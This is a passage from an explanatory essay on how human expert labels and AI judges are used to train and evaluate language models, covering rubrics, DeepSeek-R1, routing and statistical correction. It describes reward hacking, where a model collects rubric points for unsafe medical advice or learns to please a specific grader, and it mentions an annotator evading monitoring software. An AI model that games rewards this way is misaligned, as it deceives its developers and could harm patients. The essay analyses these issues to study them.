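$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If three other answers to the tenant score 11, 9 and 2 points, the average of all four is 6.75 and the standard deviation is about 3.5. The answer with the invented case gets $A = -0.5$ although it earned some points, so the model becomes less likely to write it, without the lawyer having read any of the four answers.

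*Autorubric* (2026) shows how cheap this grading has become. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 320 prompts, each with a rubric of around seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated. The model went through the prompts five times and wrote eight answers to each prompt on each pass, so the AI judge graded nearly 13,000 answers, or 40 per rubric. The judge cost about $12, a tenth of a cent per answer. If an expert charged $100 for an hour's work on each rubric, the 320 rubrics would cost $32,000, and nearly all the money would go to the experts even though the AI judge did all the grading.

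The training achieved little in this case. The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and this overstates the gain because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model.

Many criteria need no expert. Lambert gives an example rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Anyone can check that there are five and that they come from different cultures. But only one of the ten criteria mentions accuracy, so an answer that included a convincing but invented artefact could still earn nearly all the points. A curator would probably have anticipated this problem. The case for experts depends on how often such knowledge makes a difference to the trained model.

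### Physicians' rubrics against rubrics by models

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* at Scale AI, which sells expert annotation. They used HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it, nearly ten per conversation, and an AI judge applies them to the answers of the model being tested. The physicians wrote the criteria once, and researchers have since used them to train and test models.

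Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 of the conversations and kept another 1,000 for testing. Between versions, they changed only how the AI judge arrived at the reward. In the versions with rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better in their main experiments than adding up points by formula.

| Basis of the AI judge's mark in training | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
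|---|---|
| Its own impression of the answer | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Training with a judge that used a physicians' rubric raised the score by almost eleven points compared with a judge that relied on its own impression. Rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini had written from reference answers did just as well, even though physicians also wrote the criteria for the test, which should have favoured training on their rubrics. The one-point difference between the physicians' rubrics and o3-mini's is too small to mean anything, because what appears to be the same training setup, with o3-mini's rubrics, scored 35.9% in one of the paper's experiments and 37.2% in another.

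Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer did about four points worse. The expert's role here is to write or approve one good answer, and a model then derives the criteria from it. Fine-tuning the model to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%, the worst result, so a good answer seems much more useful for writing a rubric than for the model to imitate.

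Their own figures weaken the word "crucial", though. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria for all prompts also did worse, so the experiment is good evidence that specific criteria help, but much weaker evidence that a physician has to write them.

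### What the studies of 2026 found

*ClinAlign* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for experts. A model drafted medical rubrics, and physicians edited them. Training on the drafts improved the models considerably, and training on the edited versions improved them further, on both HealthBench and a test of general usefulness. The researchers think the physicians removed ambiguities and corrected badly specified criteria. They then extracted general principles from the physicians' work and had a model use them to write new rubrics. These were competitive with the edited ones, and the researchers could produce them for another 16,872 questions from real users.

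*Health-SCORE* (2026) takes a similar approach. It condenses rubrics that physicians had validated for single cases into general ones that can be reused as rewards. Experts' judgment mattered in both projects, but the aim was to reduce how much of it each new question required.

Other researchers have compared rubrics without training models on them. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models given only the question captured some of the general intent of human-written rubrics but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing the models existing rubrics for related questions helped more than expensive additional training. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that looks up medical evidence before writing rubrics. Its rubrics covered more of the key clinical points than those a model wrote without looking up evidence. Both results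 suggest that the models lacked information more than judgment. Developers can supply some of that information from medical literature, which experts also wrote, though not for AI developers.

Outside medicine, *RUBAS* (2026) compares rubrics for the safety of AI agents on 200 training examples. Rubrics written by three leading models led to broadly the same scores as a version revised by people, though the human-revised version was generally stricter. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of the human-revised version by an average of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote its rubrics five times, the corresponding measure of disagreement among those versions was 0.120. The human revision thus changed the scores about as much as asking the same model again, but it shifted them consistently towards strictness, which random variation would not do. If several models are too lenient in the same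 way, combining their rubrics will not correct the problem.

Automatic methods are still improving. *Rubricon* (2026) presents one that refines its rubrics over two rounds. A Qwen model trained on these rubrics scored higher on 500 HealthBench prompts at every stage than one trained on rubrics from the best earlier automatic method. No model in the experiment was trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so the results don't show whether automatic rubrics now work as well as expert ones. The same Gemini model graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly.

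The medical studies test the trained models mostly against criteria from physicians. Even if models can write the rubrics for training, researchers need experts to establish that they can. This need is real but modest, because a few thousand well-made test cases serve everyone working on the same problem.

### Collecting points with a worse answer

A language model in training can exploit mistakes in a rubric, just as it can exploit mistakes in a reward model. One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write concerns a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The doctor wants to know how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

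The rubric has 22 positive points. Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and tells the doctor to give all 780 units without mentioning the risk. It earns 5 points for the formula and 3 for the data, and loses only 1 for the pitfall. Advice that might injure someone therefore scores 7 out of 22, or 0.32. A lenient judge could add 3 points for showing the calculation, which would raise the score to 0.45.

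*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a remedy for this kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a higher reward without doing the task better. A language model merges a rubric's 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones, and the judge answers yes or no on each. If one broad criterion were "calculates the deficit and recommends a safe first dose", the answer with 780 units would earn no credit for it. An expert isn't needed to merge the criteria, but someone still has to know that the dose matters more than the arithmetic.

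Specialists ought to contribute most when writing pitfalls, since they know which mistakes people and models make. Gunjal and colleagues found that the trained model scored 37.2% with or without the model-written pitfalls. They suggest that anticipating important mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. Their examples also point to a simpler problem, which is inconsistent wording. The pitfall about acidosis describes the mistake, while one in a chemistry rubric describes avoiding the mistake, yet both carry a weight of −1. Read literally, the chemistry rubric takes a point away from a good answer.

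The method of writing rubrics in *QUBRIC* (2026) could introduce another kind of error. Under the instructions printed in the paper, a model compares a stronger answer with a weaker one, turns the differences into criteria, and treats whatever the two answers share as probably essential. If both answers contain the same error, the rubric may require it. An expert in the subject would probably notice the error, but a second model might not.

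### What people still did for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiable rewards where it could. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this as the way to get strong reasoning without human demonstrations, so it is the natural counterexample to the claim that experts will still be needed.

The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a raw language model, with no written replies to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned one reward if it was correct and another if it used the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

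To turn this into a product, DeepSeek brought people back for some of the work.

| Part of R1's training | Source of the answers or judgments |
|---|---|
| About 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic | Automatic checks against known answers and tests |
| Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results |
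| 66,000 comparisons for helpfulness | DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times |
| 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe | Labels based on written safety guidelines |
| About 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks | Partly data from an earlier model; people checked the accuracy of outputs |

The rewritten reasoning made the model follow instructions better, raising its score on one test from 46.6% to 71.7%. Its AIME score fell to 59.0% at the same stage, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After all the later stages, the AIME score reached 79.8%, barely higher than R1-Zero's. People therefore helped shape how R1 expresses itself but contributed hardly anything to its ability in competition mathematics.

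Even the training signal for helpfulness came mainly from an AI judge. In the final round of reinforcement learning, the win rate of DeepSeek's model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, though this may overstate the improvement because AI judges also grade that test. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Where it had no reliable reward, it relied on human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate.

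The recipe also used a great deal of expert work that DeepSeek hadn't commissioned. Other people had set the examination and competition problems and worked out the answers. For thousands of programming problems whose official tests were not public, a DeepSeek model wrote new tests, and the researchers used existing correct solutions to remove faulty tests. DeepSeek concludes that strong reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale annotation. Experts write the hard questions and create the means of checking answers. They had already produced a huge supply of both in mathematics, but there is no comparable stock of problems with a single correct answer for financial advice or nursing.

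An automatic check doesn't always make a rubric unnecessary either, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still get the full reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers research that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics. It also reports a project in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

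### What experts add to a simulated workplace

Developers train agents in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings with tools, a task and a way of scoring the result. A single prompt with a rubric isn't enough because an agent works through a task over many steps, opening files, sending messages and using software. Engineers build the software for these environments and professionals supply the contents, as in Mercor's projects where teams act out the business of an invented company.

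Suppose the invented mining company is considering a data centre. An early spreadsheet uses one electricity price, and the minutes of a later meeting record a higher one. The agent has to recommend whether to go ahead. A banker can plant the contradiction where it would plausibly occur, work out how it changes the decision and write a rubric that gives credit only for using the higher price. A program can check the final figure, but somebody with experience has to decide that this sort of mistake is worth testing for and that no other reading of the documents is equally reasonable.

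Developers spend a lot on such environments. Contrary Research says Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a single year, about as much as Surge's revenue in 2024. Not all of that money would go to experts. Some of the new suppliers, such as Prime Intellect and Mechanize, have never run a labelling business, and Contrary Research warns that Surge's position in annotation won't necessarily carry over to environments, which are a software product. An environment can also be reset and reused for thousands of attempts, so it gets even more use out of the experts' work than a rubric does.

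### How an expert's task wears out

The formula for GRPO shows precisely when a task stops being useful. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, none of them is above or below average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a reward for right or wrong only, and a model that gets the task right with probability $p$, the chance that 16 independent answers all receive the same reward is

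$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this almost never happens. At 0.9 it happens 19% of the time, and at 0.99 it happens 85% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so a task the model gets right 1% of the time is as unhelpful as one it gets right 99% of the time. Experts who write tasks to defeat a model have to aim for ones it fails often but not always. A rubric can keep a task useful for longer, because two answers with the right conclusion may still earn different scores.

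A task can go from too hard to too easy within one training run, as R1-Zero's progress on AIME suggests. Annotators notice the change too. A retail specialist in 科技迷M's version of Dzieza's article had to write requests that would make a model fail, and her time limit per task was cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, gave her draft to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Her employer's customer was paying for human expertise but got a task at least partly designed by models.

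None of this shows how many months a task stays difficult for models. In research that Surge published in January 2026, even the best models failed about 40% of the tasks in a simulated workplace, so difficult tasks still existed then. But that is a single measurement, and Surge has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the tasks. Vendors could work out from their own records how quickly customers' models learn to solve a batch of tasks, but they have little reason to disclose it.

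### Growing demand and lasting need

When tasks quickly stop being useful, demand for expert work rises in the short run because developers have to replace them. Vendors' revenue has grown as a result, and developers are extending the same methods to more professions. But revenue would grow in the same way if each profession needed only one large round of expert work. Evidence of a lasting need would be experts continuing to produce work that models can't, even after the models have learned from everything the experts wrote before.

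The experiments with rubrics don't settle this, because most of them train small models, which can learn from a stronger model's rubrics. As with AI judges, a company that already has the best model has no stronger one to learn from. *Health-SCORE* mentions Compute as Teacher, in which a model combines several of its own answers into a reference answer and derives the criteria from that. The method has been tested on HealthBench without human-written references. Like self-rewarding, it may help a model use what it has already learned, but it can't supply a drug interaction that appears in none of the model's answers.

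A direct test would have experts and a leading model each write rubrics for training that model in a field where it still makes mistakes, then compare the two trained versions. None of the studies here did this. For now, the best guide to where experts will remain useful may be Lambert's remark about AI judges. He thinks developers generally don't need to train a special judge, because the leading models are good enough, unless the task involves a lot of private information that isn't on the public internet. The same is probably true of rubrics. A model can look up the standard treatment for acidosis, but not how a particular hospital handles it when the intensive care ward is full. Much professional knowledge is like this, and some of it changes every year, so developers would have to keep buying it. They would need people who currently do the job, though not necessarily many in each profession.

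## The case for combining a small human sample with many AI labels

By Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, so a developer may do best with some of each. AI judges would label nearly all the comparisons, and a small number of human labels would correct their mistakes. Simply mixing the two kinds of label added nothing in Lee and colleagues' experiment with summaries, so researchers have looked for better ways to use the human ones. Some use routing, which sends people the pairs that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. Others have people label a random sample, measure how far the AI judge's verdicts differ from theirs, and subtract the difference.

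### Routing doubtful pairs to people

Miranda and colleagues described an early router in *Hybrid Preferences*, published in October 2024. They collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They then trained a second model to predict a reward model's performance from the characteristics of the pairs that people had labelled, such as the complexity of the request. The router picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Its mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone, and human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because an AI judge already gets the easy prompts right, while the hardest ones are difficult for ordinary raters too.

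Such a router needs thousands of human labels before it can save any. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for mistakes in the AI labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then check how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.

Suppose GPT-4o preferred answer A to answer B in three pairs, and the reward model scores A 2.5 points higher than B in the first pair, 0.1 points higher in the second and 2.0 points lower in the third. The first label fits the pattern the reward model learned from all the other labels, so it is probably right. The second fits no clear pattern, so a person checks it. The third contradicts the pattern so strongly that the researchers reverse it without asking anybody. They then train a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and repeat the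 process for several rounds. They include each human label several times in the training data so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones.

The researchers used the final reward model to label the full datasets and trained language models on the labeled data. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred these models' answers to those of the starting model.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
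|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People supplied only 6% of the labels for conversations and 7% for summaries in the two mixed versions. The choice of pairs mattered, since the same number of human labels helped much less when the pairs were chosen at random. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method beat all-human labelling because it also filtered out noisy human labels.

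The 6% figure calls for some caution. The researchers used a quarter of the data, and within it people labelled about one pair in four while the reward model labelled the rest. The human labels came from existing datasets and were unusually easy to predict. The reward model matched 91.8% of them on conversations, while Lee and colleagues' reward model, trained entirely on human labels, matched 76.0% on helpful conversations. Savings may be smaller where raters are less predictable.

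*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger project to train open reward models. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on it over about nine months. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. Each human annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so the human labels cost at most $350,000. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 of the selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a very small team can support a large preference dataset, at least for general-purpose reward models.

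### Routing when people are wrong too

Xu and colleagues treated the human label as correct by definition, so sending a pair to a person could never make the data worse. In tasks with a right answer, people also make mistakes, so a router has to estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

Combining human and AI labels can work when the AI rater's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater checked facts with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. Giving humans the cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Humans were less accurate overall, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's on those cases.

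*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI models often fail. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all questions, the raters were right and Claude was wrong, so a system that perfectly routed each question to either the raters or Claude would have been right 78.0% of the time.

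None of the practical routers came close. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of raters with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 percentage points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was better. Claude's stated confidence was a poor guide, because in a pair of one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one only about 73% of the time.

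The human raters' mistakes overlapped less with Claude's than Gemini's did, so a human opinion was potentially more useful than a second AI opinion. But the raters were ordinary online workers, and they were wrong on 15.5% of questions where Claude was right. If a router can't distinguish these questions from the 12.7% that the raters got right and Claude got wrong, it will lose about as much accuracy as it gains.

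### Correcting a win rate

Statistical correction doesn't require anyone to know which AI labels are wrong. It only requires an estimate of how wrong they are on average.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge compares 100,000 pairs and prefers A in 62% of them. People also judge 1,000 of these pairs, picked at random. On those 1,000, the AI judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer A in 54%, so the judge seems to favour A by 7 percentage points too much. The corrected estimate is

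$$\hat\theta = 0.62 - (0.61 - 0.54) = 0.55.$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the human sample is random, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the precision, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives as a formula. Let $N$ be the number of AI labels, $n$ the number of human labels, $p$ the share of pairs in which the judge prefers A, $d$ the share on which the judge and people disagree, and $b$ the judge's bias. The variance is

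$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d-b^2}{n}.$$

The formula treats the two samples as independent, and an overlap of 1% hardly changes the result. The 7-point bias can arise at many rates of disagreement, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. At a disagreement rate of 15%, the judge might wrongly prefer A in 11% of pairs and wrongly prefer B in 4%. The table compares this case with a disagreement rate of 30% and gives variances in millionths.

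| | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| From the 100,000 AI labels: 0.62 × 0.38 / 100,000 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| From the 1,000 shared pairs: ($d$ − 0.07²) / 1,000 | 145.1 | 295.1 |
| Corrected estimate | 147.5 | 297.5 |
| 1,000 human labels alone: 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000 | 248.4 | 248.4 |
| Human labels needed alone for the same precision | About 1,700 | About 840 |

With 15% disagreement, combining the 1,000 human labels with the AI labels gives an estimate about as precise as 1,700 human labels would. With 30% disagreement, the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone, because the correction adds more noise than the AI labels remove.

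A version of the method called PPI++ solves this by giving the AI labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = 0.54 + \lambda\,(0.62 - 0.61).$$

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. The best weight depends on how closely the AI and human labels move together, which statisticians measure by their covariance. On the shared pairs, the variance of single labels is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238 for the judge and 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248 for people. With 30% disagreement, the variance of the difference between them is 0.295, so

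$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{0.238 + 0.248 - 0.295}{2} \approx 0.096, \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.096}{0.238\,(1+n/N)} \approx 0.40.$$

The estimate becomes 54.4%, and its variance falls to 210 millionths. With the AI labels added, the 1,000 human labels now give about the same precision as 1,180 human labels alone, so even this poor judge helps a little. With 15% disagreement, the best weight is 0.71, and the precision matches that of about 1,950 human labels alone.

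### How much an AI judge can save

Adding more AI labels increases this benefit only up to a limit. If $\rho$ is the correlation between AI and human labels, the human sample can be worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels as it contains. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, a level at which each human label was worth about 1.5 in simulations.

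When people and the judge each prefer A in half of the pairs, $\rho$ equals $1-2d$. If the judge agrees with people 78% of the time, as Lee and colleagues' largest one did on clear cases, then adding its labels to a human sample would be less informative than making the human sample 1.5 times as large. For the judge's labels to be as informative as a tenfold increase in the human sample, the judge would have to agree with people in more than 97% of pairs.

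The human sample can be small mainly because the developer is estimating an average. With human labels on a thousand randomly chosen pairs, the developer can estimate a win rate to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the full dataset has 100,000 pairs or 10 million. Adding the AI judge's labels narrows the margin to a little over 2 points.

### Correcting the training itself

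Training requires more than a correct average, because the model has to learn which answer is better for each prompt. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore apply the correction to the loss in DPO. Their target is the model that DPO would produce if people had labelled every pair. They calculate the loss on the AI labels, then use the human-labelled pairs to estimate how much the AI labels distort it:

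$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big].$$

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model. If the human and AI labels agree, the bracket is zero and there is no correction. Suppose they disagree, and the model in training gives the AI judge's choice a 69% chance of being better. The loss is 0.37 with the AI label and 1.17 with the human label, so the correction adds 0.80 to the total. Training can reduce this by lowering the 69%. The model therefore learns the general pattern from the AI labels, and the human labels correct it where people disagree with the judge.

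Xia and colleagues prove that the trained model's expected reward falls short of the ideal model's by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right).$$

Here $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement between the judge and people, $v$ measures how complex the model is, $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on certain probabilities and weights, and $\lVert\hat w - w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. In the middle term, halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the model can represent their preferences. Because $v$ is very large for a language model and the constant is unknown, a developer can't use the bound to decide how many labels to buy.

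A second method drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers. Its error bound includes the product of the judge's error and the error in the weights, so if each is 10%, together they contribute about 1%. But the proof that this method beats using human labels alone assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, which isn't true of a judge with a lasting bias.

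In most of their experiments, the researchers took a dataset of comparisons and randomly reversed 40% of the labels to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs to serve as the human sample. The table shows the trained models' win rates against the starting model or reference answers.

| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Original labels throughout |
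|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversation | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovers most of the loss, but random reversals poorly imitate a real judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers. The last row is more realistic because a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels. However, a larger Qwen model replaced the human raters and also graded the results, so no people were involved. For the film reviews, GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels.

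The main comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the fifth of the pairs with human labels. When 40% of the AI labels are wrong at random, $\rho$ is about 0.2, and for estimating a simple average, adding the AI labels would help no more than having 4% more human labels. Training may differ, but the human labels alone could account for nearly all of the results. In a test of the second method on summaries, giving the human labels extra weight raised the win rate from 71.7% to 77.6%, which suggests that the simple correction relied too much on the AI labels.

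### What the human sample has to be like

The correction works only if the human-labelled pairs are representative. Suppose the AI judge in the invented example overstates A's win rate by 20 points on the hardest tenth of the pairs and by about 5.6 points on the rest, for an average of 7 points. If people label only that hardest tenth, the developer subtracts 20 points from 62% and concludes that A loses to B with a 42% win rate, when its actual win rate is 55%. The pairs a router chooses therefore can't also serve as the sample for a simple correction.

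Developers can still favour hard pairs if they choose pairs with known probabilities. If people label half of the hard pairs and 1% of the easy ones, each labelled hard pair counts twice and each labelled easy pair counts a hundred times. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses an initial labelled set to decide which human judgments to buy next with a fixed budget. But the usual formulas may not apply if earlier results influence later choices. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts them for ranking models in such cases.

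An average can also hide groups whose preferences the AI judge gets wrong. A group that makes up 2% of users would supply about 20 of 1,000 random labels, far too few to measure its preferences. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use AI models to predict each person's choices and collect human labels where the predictions seem worst, with extra weight for people whom the models represent poorly. Human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. That training experiment used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, so the method still needs a test on real users.

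Finally, the human labels have to be good, because the correction moves the result towards whatever the raters prefer. Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, so a correction based on their labels would have moved the results of an AI judge that favoured such answers less towards evasion. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health, and considers AI ratings a possible substitute only where the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined. A small sample makes careful expert work affordable. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each pair, 1,000 labels cost about $17,000.

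### When the model changes

A human sample measures the AI judge's bias only on the answers people saw, so the correction may not hold for a new version of the model. Suppose the sample showed that the judge overstated model A's win rate by 7 points. The developer then trains a version that writes longer answers, and because the judge scores longer answers higher, it now overstates the win rate by 12 points. If the judge's labels give the new version a 65% win rate, the old correction lowers that to 58%, but people would prefer the new version in only 53% of pairs. Collecting more AI labels would make the incorrect 58% figure look more precise.

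The weights in Xia and colleagues' method are meant to adapt old human labels to a new model. Each weight is the new model's probability of writing the two answers divided by the old model's. If both answers are 200 tokens long and the new model gives every token a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the pair gets a weight of about 2,750. A few old pairs can therefore dominate the correction. If the new model writes answers that the old one never would have, no weighting can help, because people have never judged anything like them.

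Checking whether an old sample is still good enough takes almost as many human labels as replacing it. In the example with 15% disagreement, the developer would need roughly 800 new labels for an 80% chance of detecting that the bias had grown from 7 to 12 points. It may as well collect 1,000 new labels for each important new version, which would cost between $1,000 and a little over $10,000 at Lambert's prices.

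The cost grows with the number of things the developer wants to measure separately. A thousand labels for each of 50 subjects is 50,000 labels, which at $10 each would cost $500,000, about the size of a small contract with a vendor. Few raters could judge all 50 subjects.

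## How far AI and human judgments agree, and how each goes wrong

Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample makes sense only if the human verdicts are better. People who expect AI to replace raters think AI verdicts are already about as good as human ones, while those who expect a lasting need for experts disagree, at least where the work is difficult. Both sides usually argue from agreement rates (the share of cases in which two judges reach the same verdict), which are easy to misread.

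### What an agreement rate shows

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the figures that made AI judges popular. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs of answers where both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

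Some agreement happens by chance. Two judges who toss coins agree half the time, or a third of the time if they choose at random between A, B and a tie. Chance agreement is higher when both judges usually favour the same side. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two judges each prefer model A in 90% of pairs. They would agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of pairs by chance alone, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. If each prefers A in half of the pairs, the same agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.70.

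GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which can happen when the raters make random mistakes. If each rater is right with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent, two raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 81% then implies that each is right 89% of the time. To agree with such raters in 85% of pairs, GPT-4 would have to be right 94% of the time, which would make it the better judge. But if GPT-4 and the raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, it will raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

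Agreement also depends on what the judges compare. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when two models were similar in quality, and almost always when one was much better. GPT-4 also judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It got 14 of these 20 judgments wrong, because incorrect answers misled it even on problems it could solve by itself. When given a reference solution, it got three wrong. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, but a single agreement rate for all tasks would hide the same kind of variation in a newer one.

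### Blind comparisons by professionals in GDPval

The best published comparison on professional work comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI recruited professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response. Each task takes about seven hours on average.

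For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human product with a model's, without being told which was which. Seven models each made three attempts at every task, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nearly 14,000 comparisons. A comparison took over an hour on average. The graders may sometimes have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

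The graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases, the highest share of any model. Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. These models are now more than a year old, so the study is more useful for what it shows about judging than for how it compares them.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. They recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and measured the agreement between two verdicts $H$ and $A$ as

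$$1 - |H - A|.$$

The automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Cases where one rater called a tie and the other had a clear preference count as half an agreement.

The five-point gap understates how far the automated grader falls short of the professionals, because a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50% under this formula. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50%, about three quarters of the professionals' 20.8.

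Both rates were highest for the weakest models, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of cases. Ignoring ties, two graders who independently preferred the human work 87.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases. The automated grader also agreed less with the professional graders on work by OpenAI's stronger models, where a developer would most want to rely on it.

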